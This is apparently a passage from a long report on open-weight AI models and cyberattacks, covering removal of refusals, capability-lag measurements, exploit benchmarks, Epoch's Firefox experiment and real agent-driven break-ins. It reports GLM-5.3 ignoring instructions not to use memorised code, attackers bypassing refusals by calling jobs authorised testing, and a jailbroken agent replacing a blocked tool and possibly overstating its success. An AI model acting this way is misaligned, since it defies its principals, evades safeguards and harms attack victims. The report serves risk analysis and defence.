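This test goes further than removing refusals. When Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3, they exposed abilities it already had. An attacker with more money could also train the model to hack better, so Anthropic's results may understate the worst case. The Waterloo study has a similar limit, because it measured whether models would answer harmful requests and didn't involve teaching them dangerous skills.

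OpenAI's comparison with o3 was meant to show that the altered model fell below a level of danger that OpenAI considered serious. Its comparison with other open models showed only that the altered model added little to the risk those models already posed, and that existing risk rises with each stronger release. Both comparisons depend on OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and on whether its researchers tried as hard as an attacker would. OpenAI had a reason to want a reassuring answer, but it also had more computing power and knew the model better than almost any attacker.

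The test does not protect anyone by itself, because a developer who finds that the altered version is dangerous still has no reliable way to prevent the alteration. But the simplest version of the test costs little for a company that can afford to train such a model. Anthropic spent $4,400 on altering GLM-5.3, and a developer could run the same kind of test before releasing the weights.

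## How capable open-weight agents are, and how far they trail closed models

The damage an altered model can do depends on how capable it was before it was altered. Since the summer of 2026, government institutes and security companies have tested the leading open-weight models on hacking, with results that seem to conflict. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly as good at building exploits as Claude Mythos Preview. In another company's test, GLM-5.3 worked for twenty hours without finishing a task that one closed model completed in about three and a half hours and another in about six.

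### Counting the months

Evaluators measure a capability lag by giving the same test to an open-weight model and a series of older closed models. They then find the earliest closed model that did equally well and count the months between the two releases.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applies this method to 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest normally need a specialist with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the lag was four months. The two models matched at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which had been released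 five months earlier.

AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks, where they had to plan and carry out a whole attack. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of just under seven months.

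The two GLM-5.2 results are the ends of AISI's range for the lag, four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. V4-Pro's network result falls outside that range. The model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models even when new. AISI puts less weight on the network results because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it couldn't break into the next computer or because it lost track of a long plan.

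The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August but planned to release the weights two weeks later, so the lag is longer when measured to the release of the weights than to the announcement. A lag can be calculated only after an open model has caught up, so the newest closed models don't have one yet.

### CAISI's estimates and a general index

The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, combines many tests into one scale. It assumes that each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

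P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. On CAISI's charts, each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger should succeed ten times for every failure, or about 91% of the time. The method can compare models that took somewhat different tests, but it reduces each model to a single number, so a model that is good at short puzzles and poor at long attacks gets a score somewhere in between.

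According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months, in agreement with AISI's short tasks. Its overall ability, estimated from 15 sets of tests, was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, of December 2025, a lag of six months. The individual scores, in per cent, show how much the gap varies from test to test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
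|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.8 on the science questions, but all four models score close to full marks, so the test barely distinguishes them. Their scores differ clearly on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, so no developer can have trained on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's general capability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

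Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months after GLM-5.2. CAISI again estimated that the model trailed closed models by about four months in hacking, so Z.ai had kept pace with them but not narrowed the gap. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that both versions have the same base of 700 billion weights, and that the company attributes the improvement to further training. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the ability to develop exploits had more than doubled between the two versions, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

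General indexes often give shorter lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The lag depends heavily on the open model chosen. Raschka's figure for Amazon's Ergo, for example, is almost twice the one for Kimi K3.1 Pro. None of these figures estimates hacking ability, so averaging them with those from AISI and CAISI would be meaningless.

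### GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview

Anthropic's study compares GLM-5.3 with the model the company had kept from the public. One test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Each model receives a vulnerable copy of the software and the fix, and has to turn the flaw into the most powerful exploit it can. A complete exploit lets an attacker run their own code.

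Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview produced 56 (14%), a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic also drew 100 tasks at random from a harder collection of its own. GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program in 4% of them, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had not gained full control in any.

In other experiments, on real software, GLM-5.3 worked with Anthropic's researchers to find several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a hostile page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two flaws that were already public, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome, into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a professional security researcher's attention, and cost $20.40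 at Z.ai's prices. Twenty minutes from a novice might not have been enough.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but a company that wanted to advertise its own model would be unlikely to report a near tie. CAISI and the Japanese institute also found a large improvement.

### Two tests that favoured closed models

The security company Irregular had GLM-5.3 attempt thirteen simulated attacks, each with several stages that depended on one another. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it moved between machines and repaired its own programs when they failed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical, according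 to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Irregular had seen the same progression begin in closed models with GPT-5.2, eight or nine months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Irregular did not say that the two models had equal scores, so this gap is not a lag in AISI's sense. It does suggest that open models trail closed ones most on long attacks, as AISI found with its networks.

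Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs the company examined, the model had used its memory of the original code, which can reveal what the testers changed. The rules of that test allowed this. In another test, GLM-5.3 was explicitly told not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers that way. A business that gives such an agent access to its email and files has reason to worry that it will disregard instructions, even if the business does no security work.

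Hacktron's *php2shell* describes a narrower test. The company gave five models a working exploit for one server and asked them to adapt it to another, isolated from the internet. The exploit used a serious flaw, made public in October 2026, in PHP, the language behind most websites. Hacktron sells AI security testing and discloses a partnership with OpenAI.

| Model | Weights | Result | Time | Cost |
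|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | closed | completed | 3 h 28 min | $100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | completed | 6 h 10 min | $131 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | worked on a local copy, not on the target | over 20 h | $26 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | did not complete the first stage | over 20 h | $4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | did not complete the first stage | over 18 h | $120 |

Hacktron reports only one run per model against one target, so a repeat might change the order. But all three open models failed, and Kimi cost more than the fastest closed model. GPT-5.6 Sol had already taken part in the July break-in at Hugging Face, so more than three months later, none of these open models had caught up on this task.

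### How all these results can be true

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a closed model from April, whereas Irregular's comparison was with a newer closed model, GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. An open-weight model that trails closed models by four or five months should roughly match the April model and do worse than GPT-6 Astra.

Tests comparing open and closed models have also used different tasks. Z.ai's own figures, reported by Axios, put GLM-5.3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws and behind both at exploiting them. Hacktron ran eight models in the same agent software to look for recently repaired flaws in an ordinary web application, and found the gap between open and closed models on that task "narrow and closing fast". Adapting a PHP exploit, the task in another test, was much harder because the exploit had to suit the particular server, which the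 models could examine only from outside.

Even within one test, the scoring method can make a model look closer to being useful in real attacks than it is. In joint testing by UK AISI and CAISI (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, and Kimi K3 did not build a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The best American models did so for about 20.

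Mythos Preview's results also depend on how successes are counted. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic reported that the model had built complete exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws (51%) across two versions of the test. The 14% in the GLM-5.3 study is a share of attempts. Part of the difference is probably because the earlier figure counts a flaw as exploited even if most attempts on it failed.

Agent software can change a model's results without any change to its weights. The only other model on that earlier scoreboard to build a complete exploit did so for two flaws with proprietary agent software, but for none in the standard set-up. The wording of an instruction can also matter. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests when the evaluators left out the wording that Z.ai recommends. AISI did not tune its set-up for open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a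 result. A criminal who spends a month improving the software around GLM-5.3 may therefore get more from it than any of these evaluators did.

A larger budget helps as long as the model has some chance of success. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for the closed Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it paid $12.50 and $0.28, so the price of one Opus run would cover more than 40 DeepSeek runs. If an attacker's model builds an exploit in 12% of attempts, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72%. The real chance would be lower, because successes cluster on the easier flaws. Extra tokens did not help Kimi K3.1 Pro in the PHP test, where it used thirteen times as many input tokens as Claude Mythos 5.1 and made no progress.

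Memorised answers can inflate a model's score on tests that use old public code, and Irregular has seen closed models use them too. This makes open models' lag look shorter if the open model has memorised more of the test, and longer if the closed model has. GLM-5.3 found previously unknown browser flaws for Anthropic, which memorisation cannot explain, so some of its skill is real. But memorisation may explain part of the difference between Z.ai's claims for GLM-5.2 and the model's result on CAISI's private test.

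### Does the gap matter, or the level?

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones because the lag gives defenders "preparation time", the kind of head start that Project Glasswing was meant to provide. On this view, a shrinking lag is the main concern.

In his essay on GLM-5.2, Saxe thinks the attention to the frontier is misplaced because an attacker needs only a model good enough for the target. He argues that providers' control over capable agents had been an obstacle to criminals until GLM-5.2 let them run long hacking tasks in private. He expects an underground trade in access to such models, like the existing trade in stolen passwords, so that attackers won't need their own servers. By this reasoning, even if a new closed model doubled open models' lag, the open models already in circulation would be just as dangerous.

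An invented example shows the difference between how capable open models are and how far they trail closed ones. Suppose closed models score 40 on a hacking test in January and gain five points a month, and open models follow four months behind. Suppose also that any model that scores 60 can break into a certain company's website.

| | January | May | September | Next January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
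| Closed models | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Open-weight models | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The lag stays at four months throughout. The company therefore has from May to September to find the weakness with a closed model before anyone can exploit it with an open one. After September, only repairing the weakness protects that website, but the lag still matters to the owner of a better-protected site that only a model scoring 90 can break into.

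Hacktron suggests that many valuable targets are still in that better-protected group. It hypothesizes that the flaw did not lead to mass break-ins partly because the PHP exploit is hard to adapt and most attackers have only open models to work with. It also offers a simpler explanation, that stolen data is hard to turn into money. Attackers did break into some firewalls through the flaw that month, so the gap was at best a partial barrier, and Hacktron expects it to narrow.

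Test scores also overstate what closed models offer a criminal. CAISI tested the American models with the providers' filters off to measure their full ability, but the public gets them with the filters on. For someone who cannot pass a provider's checks, a downloaded model may already be the strongest hacking tool available, even though it is months behind the best closed models.

Many targets are also easier to attack than a browser or a well-run bank. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real network with either would be harder to attack. The best closed models complete the same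 attack in six or seven of ten attempts, but a small company with no security staff is already exposed to Kimi K3.

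## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

That small company could also download Kimi K3 and use it to look for weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker does. If both sides have the same model, much depends on which side acts faster on the weaknesses it finds.

### The race to close a flaw

A software flaw usually goes through four stages. Someone finds it, the programmers responsible write a fix, they publish the fix, and the people who run the software install it. Defenders have to complete all four, while an attacker needs only one of them to lag. A cheap model that runs in private can help both sides at every stage:

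| Stage | What an attacker can do with the model | What a defender can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Search public code for flaws nobody has reported | Search the same code, and private code that attackers cannot see |
| Repairing | Turn a rumour or a leaked detail into an exploit | Draft a fix and test it |
| Publishing | Compare the code before and after the fix to locate the flaw | Check the fix and prepare the release sooner |
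| Installing | Look for machines that still run the old version and adapt the exploit to each | List the affected machines and test the update on a copy |

A private model also lets an attacker avoid filters and account bans, and lets a defender use passwords and customer records without sending them to another company. The model helps defenders least with installing fixes, which is often delayed for reasons that software can't remove. For example, a hospital cannot restart its equipment in the middle of an operation.

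Attackers were already moving faster before the autumn. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google found the numbers of published flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits, which use a flaw before any fix exists, in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. These counts do not show how many attackers used AI, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

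### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

When an open-source project publishes a security fix, the fix also shows skilled readers where the flaw is. Security researchers call the time between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines the patch gap. In the past, few attackers exploited this gap, because turning a fix into a working attack required weeks of expert work or a closed model with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes. The model built another eight from 21 Windows fixes, although Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code.

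In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight model could do similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public code before it releases the version that contains them. It labels these fixes as ordinary improvements in the code, according to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026).

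For each version, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then left it to work alone. The model had to recognise which changes concerned security, choose a flaw and build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed.

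In the most recent versions, Firefox's other protections blocked an attack that used only the flaw revealed by the fixes, so the model combined it with a second flaw that nobody had reported. Epoch reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159, released on 27 October. Attackers will now have to find another flaw to replace it, so the $1,000 estimate may be too low for later versions.

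The figure also leaves out most of what Epoch spent. The research on Firefox cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment. A criminal group would have to pay for some of that preparation, though it could reuse or sell the result. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after Epoch had spent about $100,000 on computing. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

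Epoch used GLM-5.3 through hosting services. The services could have stopped the work, but none did, and the model never refused. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, but they say that their actions otherwise looked just like a real attacker's.

### How long the gap stays open

The six Firefox versions covered 40 days, so each was current for an average of 160 hours. Suppose an attacker starts work when a version appears, and the next version contains the fix. If the exploit takes 48 hours to build, the attacker can use it for the remaining 112 hours, or 70% of the time the version is current. If it takes 12 hours, the attacker has 148 hours, or about 93%.

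Many users do not update immediately. The table shows how many hours a user is exposed if the fix is public for 160 hours, for 24 hours, or not at all before release.

| Fix is public before release for | Updates at once, 12-hour exploit | Updates at once, 48-hour exploit | Updates 3 days late, 12-hour exploit | Updates 3 days late, 48-hour exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 148 | 112 | 220 | 184 |
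| 24 hours | 12 | 0 | 84 | 48 |
| 0 hours | 0 | 0 | 60 | 24 |

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which Ament and colleagues think may still be too slow. They recommend keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship, as in the bottom row. They also advise developers not to publish several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. In open-source projects, secrecy prevents outside programmers from checking a fix before its release. Secrecy also does little to protect users who install an update three days late.

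An attacker who repeated Epoch's method for one version a week would spend about $52,000 a year on computing. That is too much for most individuals but affordable for an established criminal group. This estimate assumes that the model succeeds every time, as it did in the experiment.

### The flaws of October 2026

While Epoch was running its tests, security teams were dealing with what some called "Black October". Five serious problems became public between 16 and 23 October. They involved PHP, which about 70% of websites use; Brotli, a Google program for compressing data; Plex, which people use to stream films from their own computers; GitLab, which stores programmers' code; and eMudhra, an Indian company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity.

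The table separates attempted attacks from confirmed break-ins, using the record Hacktron compiled at the end of the month. CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

| Problem | Repaired or contained | Attempted attacks | Confirmed break-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 21 October | From 17 October | 24 firewalls and a management server |
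| Brotli | 21 October | Yes | On CISA's list, with few public details |
| Plex | Early August | From 17 October | Yes, number unknown |
| GitLab, new flaw | 21 October | None reported | None reported |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | Yes | CISA cites ongoing attacks, with no public count |
| eMudhra's signing keys | 17 October | None reported | None reported |

Closed models helped find the PHP flaws. Sundararajan, a computer scientist at IIT Delhi, wrote in The Indian Express that the AI firm Calif used OpenAI's models and that Wiz, a Google company, used its own. Researchers had suspected such a weakness since 2004 but could not build a working attack. Someone leaked the details before the fix was ready. The first fixes left out older versions of PHP, and volunteers did much of the repair work.

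The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the fix, hundreds of thousands within two hours of the announcement, and eventually millions, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). Some European governments and schools took their websites offline as a precaution, although nobody had yet confirmed a successful attack.

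The first confirmed break-ins came from a campaign on 23 and 24 October. Dream, a company that sells cyber defence, recovered the attacker's tools and logs. Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* reports that the attacker found 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them to 240 vulnerable ones and got into 24. Palo Alto Networks, which makes the firewalls, confirmed the results even though it had a commercial reason to play them down.

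The attacker's preparation included studying nine versions of the firewall's software and testing the exploit in a laboratory, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell*. The open models in Hacktron's test failed at this kind of adaptation. Dream found tools set up for DeepSeek and Kimi, along with Anthropic's Claude Code, which uses a closed model. But Dream had no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit.

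By the end of October, many people had tried to use the PHP flaws, but few had demonstrably succeeded. Wiz had not seen a complete attack succeed on the systems it monitors. Security teams had to spend time checking hundreds of supposed exploits posted online that did not work. When the threat-intelligence firm ELLIO repeated in a laboratory an attack on Brotli that it had recorded, the last step failed all 50 times. Some successful attacks probably remain undiscovered. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, said he knew of a ransomware group using the PHP flaws against firewalls, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026).

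October is weak evidence of how open weights affect the web, because we can't compare it with the same month without GLM-5.3, and closed models found the most serious flaws. October does show that finding a dangerous flaw is still a long way from using it to break into thousands of machines. Plex is the exception, because attackers succeeded within about a day after a description of the flaw was published. A fix had been available for more than two months, but many owners had not installed it.

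### Attacks that used open-weight models

Evidence of open-weight models in real attacks is stronger for simpler break-ins. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, reported on 12 November that attackers had used Cairn, an open-source agent program for testing security, against at least 19 organisations. The attackers gained access or took data at 10 of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that 13 of the 25 operations used GLM-5.2, eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash and four used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

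The attackers often typed little more than a web address and a one-line goal, and left the agent to choose each step. They told the models that every job was authorised security testing, and neither GLM nor DeepSeek refused. Cairn's log recorded access to the records of more than a million members of an American teachers' union.

The agents used familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and old flaws that the owners had not fixed. Unit 42 concludes that AI increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. It believes that one person or a small team ran the whole campaign and at one point attacked 19 organisations within two weeks. People still did some of the work, such as collecting the network addresses and shared passwords that came with one task.

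Other investigators found larger or longer campaigns. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* describes a group that used DeepSeek and ARTEX, another security-testing program, to attack more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike, which discovered the campaign, confirmed that the group got into some systems, but the figure of 200 counts targets rather than confirmed breaches. The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November.

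In another case, an agent running on DeepSeek Flash attacked a European telecommunications company for more than two weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. The operator sent it short messages such as "Go on". When security software blocked one of its tools, the agent wrote a replacement. The agent reported that it had reached millions of patient records, but an agent's account of its own success may be wrong. Malbear Labs, which found the logs, did not say whether it had checked this claim with the victims.

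On an exposed server, Google researchers found an operation that closely resembles Epoch's experiment. A group of agents compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a fix, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement. Help Net Security reports that the operator had connected both leading commercial models and models running locally, so the finding does not show how much the open-weight models contributed.

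These cases suggest that agents have improved since the summer. In Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), every attack the agent ran on its own failed, while three the hacker carried out by hand succeeded. But the hackers, software and targets differed between cases, so they do not measure how much the models themselves improved.

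A model's name in an attacker's log doesn't prove that open weights made the attack possible. DeepSeek and Z.ai also sell access to their models, and an attacker who uses such a service depends on the provider. Attackers use closed models too. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* describes Chinese hackers using ChatGPT and Claude Code. Criminals also break into companies' cloud accounts to use the models their victims pay for. Google's security company Mandiant has seen such thefts cost more than $100,000 in a day.

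Charles Li of the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 told reporters that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly capable and has few safeguards, while those on Western models take more effort to bypass. If he is right, open-weight models mainly make attacks easier and cheaper for people who might otherwise have used closed ones. As of August, TeamT5 had not recorded any attack with Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. The strongest open model may therefore not be the one that causes the most harm.

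Most of what investigators know comes from attackers who made mistakes. The hacker in the summer case, the operator of Google's exploit-writing agents and the telecom attacker all left files exposed on the internet. Careful attackers may be more successful, and nobody knows how many there are. Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Google also sell security products, so alarming findings help their business. Still, the logs they recovered are better evidence than a forecast.

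### Malware that calls a model

Some attackers write malware that calls a model. The earliest known example is LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025 and Google calls PromptSteal. CircleID's *AI-Powered Malware Evolves* reports that the Russian state hacking group APT28 used it in live operations. The program looked like an image generator, but in the background it sent prompts to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to get commands for collecting information about the victim's computer.

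Akamai's *What We Do in the Shadow (AI)* confirms that LameHug sent requests to a copy of Qwen hosted on Hugging Face rather than carrying the model with it. A host can block such requests, and a defender may notice an image program contacting an AI service. Attackers could avoid the host by running Qwen on their own server, but defenders could then look for that server.

A newer program, ClosedQuorum, queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's closed Gemini to decide what to do next. The models choose from a fixed list of actions, such as stealing data or making the infection harder to remove, and the program follows the majority. The attacker therefore doesn't need a server for sending commands, which defenders normally try to find and block. Researchers at Cisco Talos examined the code, but their copy lacked the passwords needed to contact the models, and they never saw it work against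 a real target, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026).

### Forecasts and what happened

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, several people predicted what would happen if criminals obtained a similar model. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects some of these forecasts. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said on 10 April that this "would be an actual disaster". Mowshowitz expected attackers to find unknown flaws in nearly all software and wrote, "It would be chaos." Anthropic said the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

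By September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic considered comparable to its Mythos Preview, and no disaster had followed by the end of November. This counts against the strongest reading of Wiblin's forecast. It is not evidence of what would have happened in April, because Anthropic's partners had spent five months repairing software by the time GLM-5.3 came out. Neither Wiblin nor Mowshowitz named a date or an amount of damage, and Anthropic's "could be" is compatible with almost any outcome.

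Lambert, who often writes about open models in his newsletter Interconnects, made the opposite claim in early October. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more security incidents, but only as an acceleration of the existing trend. As evidence, he noted that little seemed to have changed in the month since GLM-5.3's release.

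Lambert's claim about April cannot be tested, since nobody released Mythos. His evidence from September was also less solid than it looked. The attackers using Cairn struck in August and September, but Unit 42 did not publish its findings until November. Still, those attackers used older models and well-known weaknesses to reach more targets, which fits his idea of a faster trend.

On 30 October, after the PHP flaws and Epoch's experiment, Lambert partly revised his view. He wrote that he largely stood by the earlier article but was nervous about it, and that "fine" understated the expensive changes the software industry would have to make. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had discussed the danger reasonably. He still distinguished between technology companies working much harder and public infrastructure failing. He noted that Epoch's Firefox exploit is only one step in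 an attack, because a criminal would also have to get people to visit the page.

Two other forecasts will be easier to check. In September the software blog jyn.dev predicted that Z.ai would probably have a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra within a year, and that successful attacks on infrastructure would then be a high risk. The first part can be tested in September 2027. On 22 October Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that things would get much worse before they got better and that defenders had to "hold on for ~18 months", or until about April 2028. Clinton did not say how to measure the improvement.

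### The argument that defenders are ahead

Joshua Saxe, who formerly led Meta's tests of models' hacking abilities and has since co-founded a security company, called GLM-5.2 a security emergency but thinks AI has favoured defenders so far. In an interview with ChinaTalk after the Hugging Face break-in, he described how defenders use AI to repair large numbers of flaws and to watch networks more closely than people can. He also noted that experts have been predicting a catastrophic cyberattack since the early 2000s, but none has happened.

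Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search private code and logs that an attacker would have to steal, and they can fix a vulnerability before anyone exploits it. When a researcher reported eMudhra's weak keys, Chrome blocked them within two hours, before any attack was known.

The scale of recent repair work also supports Saxe. Hackaday reports that OpenAI used an unreleased model to search Linux for flaws that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The model produced 948 working exploits for about $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 each, while a hacking contest has paid $20,000 for one. OpenAI says it is reporting the flaws and submitting fixes. During the same ten days, other people repaired more than 100 similar flaws. But OpenAI warns that until the repairs reach users, people should assume that a well-resourced attacker with any account on an unpatched machine controls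 all of it.

OpenAI's model is closed, as are the models that found the PHP flaws and most of those credited with large numbers of repairs. Their successes show how AI can help defenders, but they are little evidence of whether open weights do. The best example of open weights helping defenders is still Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 when closed models refused. Lambert argues that open models help keep attack and defence in balance, and even Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems. A defender without access to a programme such as Project Glasswing may gain a great deal from an open model, but nobody has counted these defenders or the flaws they have repaired.

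Saxe's conclusion is also explicitly about the past. He expects governments to turn models such as GLM and Kimi into cyber weapons by training them further. He says outsiders cannot directly observe how ransomware gangs use AI, and wants a new organisation to estimate it from indirect evidence. Ament and colleagues, who demonstrated the Firefox attacks, do not say whether open weights will favour attackers or defenders overall.

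### Who cannot install the fixes in time

The main reply to Saxe is that some defenders act more slowly than others. jyn.dev argues that AI has made flaws easier to find and that installing the fixes is now the hard part. Some critical systems require a technician on site or a slow, staged update to avoid an interruption, and local governments and hospitals often lack the money for either. A fix to Linux also does not help a power company that still runs Windows Server 2012.

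The events of October support this objection. Wiz found that the number of exposed machines with the PHP flaws fell by about 67% in the first week, but nearly half of the affected organisations still had some vulnerable machines. Many of these organisations had presumably fixed most of their machines but missed a few, and an attacker may need only one vulnerable machine. By 28 October the Dutch cybersecurity centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws. It had confirmed 218 as vulnerable and 144 as fixed, and was still investigating 354.

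Even skilled volunteers made mistakes. Alpine Linux, a free operating system, runs its own copy of GitLab. Its team tried to install the fix for the earlier GitLab flaw but chose the wrong version. Attackers targeted the site on 20 and 21 October. The team then installed a newer version, but the flaw remained because the fix was in a component that Alpine had replaced with its own. Alpine found no evidence of a break-in but could not rule one out, so it rebuilt the system and reset every password.

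Large companies can also be slow to release fixes. In mid-October, Linux developers fixed a flaw in its networking code that an Anthropic researcher had reported. At the end of the month, Ubuntu and Red Hat, two of the main suppliers of Linux, still listed their versions as vulnerable. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins found about 2.1 million servers that might be reachable through a related feature. He also saw signs that someone was searching for them, though Hackaday knew of no mass attack in early November.

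Losses can grow even while software improves. Suppose a criminal attacks 20 organisations a month by hand and gets into 5% of them, which is one victim. With agents, the same person attacks 400. If defenders use AI to cut the success rate to 1%, there are still four victims a month, and they would have to cut it to 0.25% to return to one. The average success rate also doesn't show who the victims are. If large companies fix nearly all their security flaws, the remaining break-ins will fall mostly on organisations that cannot.

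Small organisations can avoid part of this problem by letting someone else run their software. GitLab fixed its hosted service before it announced the October flaw, so customers there had nothing to install. Amazon scheduled automatic Brotli updates for many of its cloud customers by the end of the month, though those who had packaged their own copy of the affected software had to rebuild it themselves. People who run Plex at home had to install the August fix themselves, and anyone who had not done so was open to attack when the details came out in October.

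## What happens when anyone can run an autonomous agent

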